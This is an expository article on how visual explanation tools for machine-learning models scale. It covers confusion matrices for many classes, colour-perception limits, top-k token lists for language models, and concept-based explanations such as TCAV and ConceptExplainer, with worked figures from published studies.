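# Scalability limits of visual tools for explaining AI models

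## What explanation tools draw, and what it means for them to scale

An explanation tool is a visual system that helps a person understand a trained machine-learning model. It draws parts of the model, or numbers computed from it, as charts, maps and diagrams that the person can click, filter and zoom. Researchers call the field that builds such tools visual analytics for machine learning, or VIS4ML. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the field's early work and found three groups of users: people who develop models, people who apply models that others have built, and non-experts who want to learn how a model works. For all three groups, a larger model or dataset means more to draw, but the screen and the person looking at it stay the same. A tool's scalability is how well it still works as the amount to draw grows.

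### One small classifier

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) is a teaching tool built around Tiny VGG, an image classifier small enough to draw in full. The network's input is a colour photograph of 64 × 64 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or 12,288 in total. Its output is one score for each of K = 10 classes, or possible answers: lifeboat, ladybug, bell pepper, pizza, school bus, koala, espresso, red panda, orange and sport car. The highest-scoring class is correct for 70.8% of the validation images.

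Between input and output lie layers of neurons. A neuron is a small computing unit that takes numbers from the layer before it and outputs a number, its activation. Tiny VGG is a convolutional network, in which a neuron repeats one calculation at every position in the image and so outputs a whole grid of activations, an activation map. The neuron slides a small grid of weights across its input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. A following step replaces negative results with zero. Pooling layers then shrink the maps. After four convolutional layers and two pooling layers, ten maps of 13 × 13 remain, or 1,690 numbers. The output layer computes a weighted sum zᵢ of those numbers for each class i, and a function called softmax turns the ten sums into scores that add up to one:

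pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

One thing a tool might draw from this network is a confusion matrix, a K × K table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. For Tiny VGG, the matrix has 100 cells. The cell in row "koala", column "red panda" gives the number of koala photographs that the model labelled red panda.

A tool might also show a neuron's top images, the ones that produce its highest activations. These come from a probe set, the collection of inputs run through the model to record activations, so a different probe set can give different top images for the same neuron. A person may notice that the top images are all striped. "Striped" is a concept, a property that people can name and a tool can use to describe what the model responds to.

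To draw a map of activations, the tool treats the 1,690 numbers that an image produces in the last pooling layer as the coordinates of a point. A projection method such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP reduces these to two coordinates, with some distortion, and the tool plots one dot per image.

Finally, some tools draw the network as a graph of layers. The opening view of CNN Explainer shows each neuron as a small heatmap of its activation map, with lines to its inputs that appear when the user hovers over it. Wang and colleagues wanted to show all layer outputs and connections in a single view, which is feasible with ten maps in the last hidden layer and ten output classes. Hohman and colleagues note that such diagrams work well for smaller networks but become "hairballs" of crossing lines for complex ones.

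### Three things called "feature"

The word "feature" has three meanings in this literature, so a claim that a tool handles a thousand features means little until the reader knows which meaning applies.

An input feature is one variable given to the model, such as a column in a table of loan applicants or one of the 12,288 numbers in a Tiny VGG input image.

A hidden dimension is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, and the layer's width is the number of coordinates. The last pooling layer of Tiny VGG has a width of 1,690 if one counts every position in every map.

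A learned feature is a direction in the space of activations that a sparse autoencoder has found and that researchers take to stand for one meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite the activation vector x of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and for any one input nearly all the a's are zero. Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses m, so the number of learned features can far exceed the layer's width. Some tools already use these features. Latent Scope uses sparse autoencoders for search and clustering, and is one of the tools that *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) compares with its own.

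Table columns, hidden dimensions and learned features differ in how they are labeled for a reader. A column usually has a name, a hidden dimension has only an index, and a learned feature has no label until a person or another model writes one.

### Scalability as a function

"Scalable" is a loose word too. Richer, Pister and colleagues (2022), in *Scalability in Visualization*, found inconsistent uses of it in a survey of 127 papers and proposed a common form for such claims:

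f : (S; R, A) ↦ E

S is the problem size, the quantity expected to grow: data points, classes, simultaneous users or sometimes the pixels of the output image. R is the resources, such as processors, memory and screens. A is the assumptions, such as the range of sizes worth considering and how much effort is acceptable. E is the effort, measured so that lower is better. It can be computing time or memory, but it can also be clutter on the screen or a reader's time and errors. A tool has a scalability problem when, with the given resources, a larger S raises E above what the assumptions allow, so the same tool can scale for one purpose but not for another.

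Richer and colleagues distinguish three things that "more scalable" can mean:

- **The curve has a better shape.** Effort grows slowly with size, for instance linearly. One standard way of laying out a graph needs the shortest path between every pair of nodes, so ten times as many nodes take about a hundred times the memory. An approximation that grows almost linearly is more scalable in this sense.
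- **The tool handles a larger size at the same effort.** Here f_new(S_new; R, A) = f_old(S_old; R, A), with S_new larger than S_old.
- **The tool needs less effort at the same size.** Here f_new(S; R, A) ≤ f_old(S; R, A) for all or most sizes of interest.

A tool can become faster without changing how its computing time grows with the number of points. Suppose computing time grows with the square of the number of points, and a new version runs twice as fast at every size. Its computing time still grows with the square, so it can handle only about 1.4 times as many points in the time the old version needed.

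Embedding Atlas, a tool from Apple, makes a good test case because its developers varied the size and published the machine. It runs in a web browser and draws maps of embeddings, which are vectors that represent texts or images, such as the activations of a layer. Its rendering test fits the model like this:

| Component | In the test by Ren and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Problem size S | Number of points; in a further test, number of categories at 5 million points |
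| Resources R | Apple M1 Pro, 32 GB of memory, 10-core CPU, 16-core GPU |
| Assumptions A | Synthetic data, a view of 1600 × 1600 pixels, no stated minimum frame rate |
| Effort E | Time to draw one frame |

Ren and colleagues measured 60 frames per second up to 4 million points and 25 frames per second above 10 million. The mode that draws densities ran at 46 frames per second with 5 million points. These rates are equivalent to about 17, 40 and 22 milliseconds per frame, or roughly 4 milliseconds per million points in each case. There are only three readings, but they fit a straight line, which is some evidence that the time per frame grows linearly with the number of points.

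Assessing scalability in the other two senses would require timing a second tool on the same machine. Ren and colleagues claim smoother interaction than earlier work, but they compare Embedding Atlas with five other tools using a checklist of features, and they report frame rates only for Embedding Atlas.

A measured limit is the size beyond which effort became unacceptable in a test that varied the size. For an analyst who insists on 60 frames per second, 4 million points is a measured limit. A stated limit is a size that authors say their tool can handle, whether or not they tested it. *WizMap* (2023), which presents a similar browser tool, gives a stated limit of "millions of embedding points" in its abstract.

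### The computer, the screen and the reader

A frame rate measures only the computer's performance. *Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics* (2025) treats computation and human perception as two hard constraints that a system must meet at the same time. Treating the screen as a third constraint also helps, since either pixels or the reader's attention can run out first.

Embedding Atlas can handle the computation for 4 million points, but a 1600 × 1600 view has only 2.56 million pixels. Even if the points were spread evenly, there would be more than one per pixel on average, and real embeddings clump. The tool offers density contours and automatic cluster labels to help with this. Ren and colleagues left a user study for later work, so it is unknown how many points a reader can make sense of in this tool.

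A tool can also draw few enough points to read but take too long to choose them. Blue-noise sampling picks a subset of points that balances dense and sparse areas better than other common sampling methods. In the analysis in *Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics*, it took about 3.6 hours to choose 250 points from 3.5 million records. That is too slow for interactive exploration, even though 250 points fit on any screen and a reader can look over them in a minute.

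A tool can also run fast enough and fit on the screen but still be too hard to read. *Visual Designs for Binned Aggregation of Multi-Class Scatterplots* (2018) separates growth in data items from growth in classes. Bins can hold more items without adding marks to the screen, but the paper puts the limit of one approach at roughly ten classes, although an eleventh would require almost no extra computation.

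The reader's limit is also the hardest to establish. A programmer can time a rendering loop in an afternoon or work out on paper how its running time grows, but Richer and colleagues doubt that theory alone can settle how human performance scales, and they recommend experiments. One experiment they describe compared graphs drawn as matrices with graphs drawn as nodes joined by lines. It varied the number of nodes and the density of links, and recorded participants' response times and accuracy on seven tasks, such as finding the best-connected node. Here, the participants' time and errors serve as E in f.

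### Aggregation, filtering and sampling

When there is too much to draw, designers reduce the number of marks. In *Hierarchical Aggregation for Information Visualization*, Elmqvist and Fekete call the cap on marks a "visual entity budget" and note that it can be set to maintain the frame rate or to limit clutter. These two budgets can differ greatly. For Embedding Atlas, the frame-rate budget would be about 4 million points, and the clutter budget is probably far lower.

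There are three usual ways to stay within a budget, and each discards something different.

Aggregation replaces many items with one mark that summarises them. *imMens* (Liu, Jiang and Heer, 2013) divides a plot into bins and colours each bin by the number of records in it. It ran at close to 50 frames per second on anything from thousands to billions of records, because the number of bins does not depend on the number of records. In a sense S has stopped growing, so Richer and colleagues regard summarising as a trade-off between problem size and the amount of information shown, one that their model does not yet describe well.

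A mark that stands for many items can show their count, average, extremes or full distribution, and it hides whatever that summary leaves out. The average of two separate clusters lies in the empty space between them, so Elmqvist and Fekete seem too generous in considering any such aggregate a faithful abstraction of the items under it. If a bin in a map of Tiny VGG's activations holds 80 koalas and 20 red pandas, colouring it by majority hides the red pandas. Even a plain count can hide rare items, because the fullest bin may hold thousands of times more records than the sparsest, and a naive colour scale then makes the sparsest invisible. Liu and colleagues therefore give every non-empty bin a minimum luminance or opacity of 0.15. *WizMap* computes summaries at several resolutions, so a user can recover detail by zooming in, though only for one region at a time.

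Filtering keeps only the items that meet a condition. It preserves all the detail of those items but loses their context. *Mr. Plotter* (2021) rules it out for overviews because a filtered subset is unrepresentative by construction. Filtering can also still leave many items to draw. In an example from Embedding Atlas, a user filters 196,630 wine reviews by three countries and a range of scores, and 140,732 remain.

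Sampling draws a subset at random. It tends to preserve broad trends, and each sampled item is a real one that the reader can open and inspect, but most rare cases are lost. If a million images include ten mislabelled koalas, a 1% sample has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of missing all ten. Stratified sampling, which draws separately from each subgroup, can keep small groups represented, but only if somebody knows beforehand which groups matter.

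Liu and colleagues show what sampling loses by mapping more than four million check-ins from Brightkite, a location-sharing service. They are arguing for their own method, but the difference is easy to see in the maps. Their binned map shows a trail of check-ins across the Gulf of Mexico and along the Texas coast, from an account that reported the position of Hurricane Ike in 2008. The map of a stratified sample is missing both this trail and the traffic along the interstate highways, and its dense regions are still over-plotted.

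## The number of output classes

A confusion matrix for K classes has K² cells. Tiny VGG has 10 classes, so its matrix has 100 cells, few enough to print the count in each. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs a million cells. The K cells on the diagonal hold the counts of correct predictions, and the other K(K − 1) hold the counts of errors, which are usually what a developer wants to look at.

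A confusion matrix is the hardest of these visualizations to scale because K classes require K² cells, and at large K there is also too little data to fill them. Other visualizations grow more slowly. A map of activations needs one colour per class, and a tool that shows separate concepts or a separate layer diagram for each class needs K sets of them.

### A million cells and 50,000 images

The usual example of a many-class problem is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A yearly competition used a subset with 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) drew confusion matrices for several networks from those 50,000 images in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*

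Each image adds one to a single cell of the confusion matrix, so at most 50,000 of the million cells can be non-zero. The real number is much lower because all correct predictions fall in the 1,000 diagonal cells. Alsallakh and colleagues found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, misclassified 42.6% of the validation images. Those 21,300 errors could fill at most about 2% of the off-diagonal cells. A more accurate network leaves even more cells empty.

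An empty cell is weak evidence that two classes are never confused. Suppose a network labels 1% of all mushroom photographs as some other particular class. The probability that this never happens among 50 mushrooms is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the matrix misses a confusion of this kind more often than it catches it. Even a confusion that affects 6% of a class has about a one-in-twenty chance of leaving its cell empty. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% confusion at least once, a developer would need 299 images of the class, or 299,000 for all 1,000 classes. The training images are numerous enough, at about 1,200 per class, but a network has already adjusted itself to those, so its errors on them are a poor guide to its errors on new images.

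With 50 images per class, the share of cells that can be non-zero is at most 50/K once K exceeds 50:

| Classes | Cells | Images | Largest possible share of non-zero cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 100% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 400,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.25% |

The last row is roughly the size of the full ImageNet collection. A larger screen would not change any of these figures, because only more labelled images can fill the cells.

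Screen height also limits how many classes a tool can show. A 1920 × 1080 pixel display fits just over 1,000 rows if each is one pixel high, but only about 90 if each has a class name 12 pixels high.

### How many colours a reader can use

A tool can colour each dot on a map of activations by class to show which classes overlap. For K classes, this takes K colours instead of the K² cells of a confusion matrix. However, readers struggle to tell the colours apart long before K reaches 1,000.

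Design guides disagree about how many categories make a visualization difficult to read. Wang, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Visualization Perception with Psychological Phenomena*, list recommended limits including six, eight, ten and eleven categories, and find little evidence for them. *Choosing Effective Colours for Data Visualization* traces an old rule of five to seven colours to anecdotal evidence, given without explanation, in research on military displays.

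In *Measuring Categorical Perception in Color-Coded Scatterplots*, Tseng, Quadri and colleagues (2023) showed participants scatterplots with two to ten classes, using ten palettes from popular charting tools, and asked them to pick the class whose dots had the highest average position. Someone who mixes up two colours averages the wrong dots, so the task measures confusion between classes as well as errors in averaging. The task became harder as the number of classes grew, and the choice of palette also affected performance.

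A follow-up study, *Revisiting Categorical Color Perception in Scatterplots* (Tseng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used the same task with 100 participants and 20 palettes. Over two to ten classes, participants averaged 91.44% correct answers with categorical palettes, which vary mainly in hue, and 81.11% with palettes that shade a single hue from light to dark. Accuracy with the non-categorical palette families dropped noticeably between five and six classes and then stayed fairly level up to ten, but accuracy with categorical palettes did not drop significantly at six.

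Wang and colleagues went up to 15 classes and added other tasks. Some participants saw classes marked by colour, others by shape. One group of tasks asked how many classes a plot contained, after a view of three or ten seconds. The others asked which class had the strongest correlation, or which formed the tightest cluster, with up to 30 seconds to answer. Accuracy fell between five and six classes in every case:

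| Task | Participants | Fall in accuracy from five to six classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the classes, 3 seconds | 103 | 24% |
| Count the classes, 10 seconds | 102 | 16% |
| Find the strongest correlation | 98 | 12% |
| Find the tightest cluster | 102 | 14% |

Below six classes, each added class lowered accuracy by only 3–4%. Between five and eight, each one lowered it by about 16% in the counting tasks and 8% in the other two. Beyond twelve, accuracy hardly changed. Luck explains little of the drop at six, because a participant who guesses among the listed classes is right 20% of the time with five classes and 17% with six.

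Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to subitizing, people's ability to take in a handful of items at a glance without counting. They argue that a shortage of distinct colours is not the cause, because people can readily name at least thirteen. Subitizing could plausibly explain why readers struggle with eight distinct colours, but the experiments recorded only accuracy, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause. They advise designers to stay within six categories where possible, though their own results would support a limit of five.

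Good colour palettes produced better results than the table's figures, which pool colour with shape. Shape did worse in the correlation and clustering tasks. Comparing averages may also be easier than counting classes in three seconds. The experiments suggest that a careful palette can serve ten classes for a simple comparison, but that readers' quick estimates of the number of classes become unreliable at about six. Both limits depend on how many errors are acceptable.

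All three studies used small, clean plots of 400 × 400 pixels with 10 to 40 dots per class. A map of real activations can have thousands of overlapping dots, which seems unlikely to raise the limit.

Using colour and shape together might raise the limit somewhat. Wang and colleagues did not test that combination, but *Redundant is Not Redundant* (2026) studies it with CatPAW, a tool that automates the design of combined palettes. One of its experiments measured how well pairs of colours from a set of 39 support estimates of correlation. The example plots have up to nine classes. Such data can help a designer choose the best nine colours, but a ten-colour palette for 1,000 classes would still have to use each colour for 100 classes.

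### A wheel for twenty classes

A confusion matrix records the class the classifier chose for each image but not the probabilities behind that choice, so a near miss looks the same as a bad error. *Visual Methods for Analyzing Probabilistic Classification Data* (Alsallakh, Hanbury and colleagues, 2014) proposed the confusion wheel to show these probabilities.

The wheel is a ring with one sector per class. Inside each sector, a histogram running from the inner edge to the outer edge shows the probabilities the classifier assigned to that class across the samples. Colours separate correct predictions from false positives and false negatives. Chords across the middle join classes that the classifier confuses, and a chord's width at each end shows how many samples were misclassified in that direction.

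For a set of 10,992 handwritten digits, the wheel shows that one classifier assigned probabilities of at least 90% to nearly all the samples it labelled as 4 or 6, but to only 48% of those it labelled as 5. A table of counts would not show this difference. A developer can select the samples labelled as 5 with lower probabilities and look for a property that sets the errors apart.

Alsallakh and colleagues say that the wheel can show up to 20 classes at once, but they did not test readers with different numbers of classes. Both datasets they describe, the digits and about 40,000 samples from an industrial partner, have ten classes. The limit is reasonable given the wheel's geometry. Twenty classes get 18 degrees of the circle each and can have up to 190 chords between them, whereas 1,000 classes would get about a third of a degree each and could have up to 499,500 chords.

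Readers may need a lower limit on the number of classes. One view colours each misclassified sample by its true class, so 20 classes need 20 colours, well above the range where people performed best in the colour experiments. The design takes time to learn even with ten classes. About 30 minutes into a presentation of the findings, one expert in the industrial data asked what the histograms meant.

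For more than 20 classes, Alsallakh and colleagues suggest showing a subset, such as the classes most often confused with each other. Like other filtering, this can leave out important information. A class with a large total error may not be shown if its errors are spread widely, with only a few samples misclassified as each of fifty other classes.

### Ordering and grouping a thousand classes

Placing similar classes next to each other in a large confusion matrix gathers the errors into square blocks along the diagonal, whereas alphabetical order scatters them. Alsallakh and colleagues built a tool called Blocks around this observation in 2017.

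Blocks orders the rows and columns of the confusion matrix by a class hierarchy, which for ImageNet comes from WordNet, a database of English words that groups birds under vertebrates and vertebrates under organisms. If no hierarchy exists, the user can run an algorithm that rearranges the matrix to bring similar classes together, check whether blocks appear, and repeat the step inside each block. The tool leaves the diagonal out of the colour scale because correct predictions would otherwise make the errors hard to see. Cells with no errors stay white, and an optional logarithmic scale makes rare errors more visible.

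In the confusion matrices for ImageNet, more than 98% of the errors fell in two blocks, one for natural objects such as plants and animals and the other for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If the blocks were equal in size and errors fell at random, they would hold about half of the errors, so the networks clearly distinguished the two groups. The finding is less helpful for locating individual errors, because two equal blocks still contain 500,000 cells and the user has to examine the smaller blocks inside them.

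Alsallakh and colleagues also used the hierarchy to study the depth at which a network tells groups apart. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of one layer at a time and examined its confusion matrix. Activations from early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the network's final output did, but telling similar classes apart, such as breeds of dog, took later layers. Training followed a similar order. After one pass through the training images, AlexNet's confusion matrix showed the major blocks, and later passes narrowed the errors to smaller groups.

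"Ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar" were exceptions, because activations from the middle of GoogLeNet, a deeper network, gave better predictions than its last layer. These images contain simple shapes, and the extra layers apparently did not help.

Alsallakh and colleagues then used the pattern to change AlexNet. They attached extra outputs to its convolutional layers and trained each to predict groups, starting with three broad groups at the first layer and adding more at later ones. They removed the extra outputs after training. The right class was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.02% of images, down from 19.6%. This gain is good evidence that the hierarchy matters to this network on this dataset, but weaker evidence for Blocks, because the tool's own designers found the pattern. An outside expert praised Blocks, but its designers say a usability study is still to come.

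An overview of a large confusion matrix can hide individual confusions. Blocks can draw a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix without scrolling, but at one pixel per cell a lone error is barely visible. An optional halo enlarges each non-zero cell to 3 × 3 pixels, which makes errors easier to find but also tints neighbouring cells that are empty. Filtering can hide confusions too. One of the published views keeps only cells with at least ten errors, which, with 50 images per class, removes every confusion that affects less than 20% of a class.

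For matrices with more than 1,000 classes, Alsallakh and colleagues suggest merging neighbouring cells, but acknowledge that the result no longer shows confusion between individual classes. Confusions within a group would disappear first. In the ImageNet matrix, the frequent ones include "missile" with "projectile, missile", and "coffee mug" with "cup". The first pair is the same class listed twice and the second is two closely related types of object, so the labels are at fault in both cases. Such problems affect about 5% of the classes. All four classes here are artefacts, so a map of the two main groups would count these confusions as correct.

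In the group statistics in Blocks, a prediction also counts as correct when the true and predicted classes belong to the same group. AlexNet separates dogs from other animals but often mistakes one breed for another, so it scores well on dogs as a group and poorly on individual breeds.

Neo, a later tool from Apple, lets the user choose where to accept this loss. In *Neo*, Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2021) first surveyed 20 people at the company who work on classifiers. Most handled fewer than 50 classes, although some had more than 100. Nine worked with hierarchical classes, typically two to four levels deep. Neo keeps the familiar matrix but lists the classes as a tree along each side. Clicking a group combines its rows into one row and its columns into one column.

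Folding adds up cells. Take a group "citrus" made of oranges and lemons. If X is the true class and Y the predicted one, then

P(X = citrus, Y = citrus) = P(orange, orange) + P(orange, lemon) + P(lemon, orange) + P(lemon, lemon)

where the first name in each pair is the true class. The sum is valid because no fruit is in two classes at once. Görtler and colleagues call the rows and columns "mutually independent" at this point, but the property that they need is that the classes are mutually exclusive.

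Two of the four terms are errors, but folding counts them as successes. Suppose a classifier is given 100 oranges and 100 lemons. It labels 65 of the oranges correctly, 30 as lemons and 5 as apples. It labels 70 of the lemons correctly, 25 as oranges and 5 as apples. Folding oranges and lemons into citrus puts 190 of the 200 fruits in one cell. A reader sees 95% accuracy for citrus, although the classifier labels only 67.5% of the individual fruits correctly.

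Folding 1,000 classes into 30 groups of about equal size reduces the matrix from 1,000,000 cells to 900. Opening one group gives 62 rows and columns, or 3,844 cells, with the other 29 groups still there for context. The user can also replace the whole view with the contents of one group. Either way, a confusion between two particular classes in different groups appears only if the user opens both groups, and 30 groups make 435 pairs. The user can choose which pairs to open by looking at the sums in the folded cells, unless the confusion is too small to stand out there.

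A hierarchy helps less with classifiers that give several answers at once. If a model predicts a fruit (apple, orange or lemon) and a taste (sweet, sour or tangy), there are nine possible answers, so the confusion matrix has 81 cells. With m outputs of K classes each, it has K²ᵐ cells. Neo can ignore one output by summing over it, fix it at one value, or nest one output inside the other. Summing over taste hides any error that occurs only with sour fruit. Nesting keeps such errors visible but brings back all the cells.

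In *MLMC*, Doknic, Möller and Kralj (2025) move away from the matrix for this reason. Their tool compares several classifiers whose inputs can each have more than one label, and it lets users start from the instances, the labels or the classifiers. They report favourable results from a user study and call the tool a scalable alternative to confusion matrices. That claim is about the tool's design, and the abstract gives no number of labels for it.

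### A vocabulary as a set of classes

A language model is also a classifier. It takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens, and newer models often have more than 100,000. When a developer tests a model on existing text, the true class is the token that comes next.

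A confusion matrix for GPT-2 would have about 2.5 billion cells and, at one pixel per cell, would cover about 1,200 screens. A test on a million tokens of text could fill at most 0.04% of the cells. Common tokens such as "the" and the comma would account for much of the text, so the rows for rare tokens would be almost empty.

Even a complete confusion matrix for a language model would be misleading. A sentence that continues with "large" could often have continued with "big", but the matrix would count "big" as an error. The output classes are also harder to group, because WordNet includes words such as "mushroom" but not commas or fragments such as "ing".

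Tools for language models therefore often show a top-k list, which gives the k most probable tokens at one position, with their probabilities. For k = 10, the list is easy to read and shows how much more probable the top token is than the closest alternatives.

A list of the ten most probable tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 leaves out the other 50,247. Suppose the ten listed probabilities add up to 0.62 and the tenth is 0.01. The missing tokens share the remaining 0.38, and none can be more probable than the tenth, so at least 38 of them must have some probability. The list doesn't show how the remainder is distributed. It could consist of 38 close synonyms at 0.01 each, or it could be spread thinly over thousands of unrelated tokens. The first would suggest uncertainty about the word but not the meaning, and the second would suggest broad uncertainty about what comes next. A tool can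 at least show the total remainder in an eleventh row. If it rescales the ten probabilities to add up to one, the reader cannot tell that a remainder exists.

The ranking can mislead because one answer can have several tokens. Vocabularies commonly contain separate tokens for "yes" with and without a capital letter, and with and without a space before it. If three of these have probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 and a single token for "No" has 0.25, then "No" comes first in the list although "yes" has 0.45 in total. Adding up the variants solves this case, but somebody has to decide which tokens mean the same thing, and this grouping can hide differences, as folding a matrix does.

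Looking only at a model's top few guesses caused problems even with 1,000 classes. Researchers often compared ImageNet classifiers by top-5 error, which counts a prediction as correct when the true class is among the five best guesses. Alsallakh and colleagues think this is why duplicate classes, such as the two missile classes, went largely unnoticed. A network that ranked the wrong missile class first would usually rank the right one second, so the prediction still counted as correct.

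The true token may also be missing from the list, and then the reader cannot tell whether it ranked 11th or 40,000th. A tool can address this by recording the true token's rank at every position and plotting how often each rank occurs. Alsallakh and colleagues drew such a chart for the handwritten digits and found that accepting the second guess would have corrected about 8.3% of the samples. The chart's size grows with K rather than K², and wide bins for the higher ranks can keep it small for a vocabulary of any size. The chart does not show which tokens the model preferred to the true one.

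A top-k list also covers only one position in the text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, GPT-2 computes about 50 million probabilities. With k set to ten, the lists show 10,000 of them, spread across 1,000 separate lists. To understand how the model behaves over the whole text, a reader has to choose which positions to open or use a summary, such as the rank chart, to find them.

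## The number of concepts and input features a person can use

Confusion matrices and top-k lists show what a model answers, but not what in the input led to the answer. Many tools explain this by listing the concepts or input features that influenced the model, with a number for each. Such a list can have hundreds of entries, and the reader has to recognise each one, weigh it and combine it with the others.

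### Making an explanation from labelled concepts

A simple concept explanation is a weighted sum. A researcher takes a probe set in which people have marked the concepts in every image, runs the images through the model, and fits a formula that predicts the model's answer from the marked concepts alone. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, did this for a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They introduced the idea to participants with a formula for "golf course":

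score = 3.71 + (2.61 × grass) + (1.85 × sky) + (1.03 × person) − (1.94 × building) − (1.75 × wall) − (0.87 × road)

Each concept counts as 1 if it is in the photograph and 0 if it is not. A photograph with only grass and sky scores 3.71 + 2.61 + 1.85 = 8.17 for "golf course". One with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78. The formula for "street" gives the second photograph 5.83, so the explanation favours "street" over "golf course".

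The formula can use only concepts labeled in the probe set. For the same network, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one probe set, but plaything and road with another.

A method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, looks inside the network instead. To find out whether "striped" matters to the class "zebra", a researcher takes these steps:

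1. Collect some images of stripes and some random images without stripes.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary stands for "striped".
4. For each zebra image, compute the gradient, which is the change in that layer's activations that would raise the zebra score fastest. Check whether it points towards "striped" or away from it.
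5. Report the fraction of zebra images for which it points towards "striped".

A result near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence. The researcher repeats the steps with other random images and keeps the concept only if its result differs reliably from 0.5. The result is the share of images in which the concept raises the zebra score, regardless of how much, so a concept that raises it very slightly in every image gets the maximum of 1.

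### Discovering concepts automatically

Collecting images for every concept by hand is slow. ACE (automatic concept-based explanations) finds candidate concepts by cutting up the images of a class and grouping similar pieces. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) combined ACE with TCAV in an explanation tool for people without AI expertise, and applied it to GoogLeNet and ImageNet.

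By default, the tool samples 50 images of a class and cuts each one at three resolutions, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments. This gives up to 7,250 patches per class. The tool runs the patches through the network and groups their activations into ten clusters, each a candidate concept. TCAV then removes the candidates without a consistent influence. The remaining concepts have no names, so the user must work out from the patches what each concept represents.

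ACE extracts concepts from each class separately, so the number of concepts grows linearly with the number of classes. Huang and colleagues obtained 1,211 concepts from 143 classes, or about 8.5 per class. At that rate, all 1,000 ImageNet classes would produce nearly 8,500. Many would be near-duplicates, since ACE can extract a snowy background once from the husky images and again from the wolf images.

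A method that searches all the classes together can avoid much of this repetition. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for 70 concepts across 50 animal classes, with 53 left after removing duplicates. One of them, a grassy texture, applied to squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Fifty-three concepts is about one per class, but Yeh and colleagues chose to start with 70, so the result does not show how many concepts a network needs.

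ConceptExplainer keeps duplicate concepts and groups them by clustering the concepts a second time. An early prototype drew each concept as a dot on a projection, but the dots overlapped. The final version gives each concept its own hexagon in a grid and draws dark borders around the clusters. Clicking on a cluster lists its concepts in order of influence, and clicking on a concept shows its patches. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a cluster contains stripe concepts from both zebras and lionfish.

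Like other forms of aggregation, the clusters hide some detail. The tool treats concepts in the same cluster as similar and concepts in different clusters as unrelated, even if they look almost the same. A cluster's average influence can also mislead, since 0.5 may mean either no influence or an even mix of strong positive and strong negative influences. By default, the tool uses the number of clusters that separates the concepts most cleanly, which may be more than a reader can work through.

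Ten people took part in the evaluation, nine of them computer science graduate students. They inspected one class at a time, compared two similar classes, looked for concepts shared by seven kinds of vehicle, and then explored freely. Each class had ten concepts, so the largest task involved at most 70. Participants generally rated the tool as easy to use, but some got stuck on concepts whose patches had no visible theme, and four found it hard to match concepts to parts of an image. Three deep-learning experts, interviewed separately, also found the tool easy to understand.

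Huang and colleagues report ratings and comments, but not how accurate or fast users were with different numbers of concepts. The study is reasonable evidence that novices can explore a few related classes with the tool. It provides little evidence about whether they can navigate 1,211 concepts, and none about 8,500.

### Comparing 8, 16 and 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the number of concepts in an explanation. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each one a single type of explanation. Three groups saw weighted sums of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw only ten example photographs for each class.

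Participants in the concept groups looked at a photograph and ticked every concept they could see in it. The interface used the ticks to compute scores for four scene classes, and the participant then guessed which of the four the network had chosen. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the network's choice the highest score, so anyone who recognised every concept could answer correctly by picking the class with the highest score.

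| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Photographs per participant | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts recognised, of those present | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions of the network's choice | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

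The group with 32 concepts saw half as many photographs because the full set took too long and overwhelmed people. Even so, these participants spent only about 1.4 seconds on each concept, compared with 2.2 seconds in the group with eight. Haste may partly explain the fall in recognition. The concepts may also have been harder to recognize, because the longer lists included small or uncommon things such as an ashcan, a bucket and a pedestal alongside wall and sky. The experiment cannot separate the effect of having more concepts from the effect of having harder ones.

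Accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. For the concept groups, a prediction counts as correct in the last row if the participant's ticks gave the network's choice the highest score. The standard deviations were all above 22 percentage points, so differences of one or two points mean little. Missing a concept may have mattered less in the longer lists, where many weights are small. In one 32-concept formula, "skyscraper" has a weight of −2.73 and "mountain" only 0.07. Participants were only slightly more accurate with concept explanations than with example photographs, and they got through the photographs faster.

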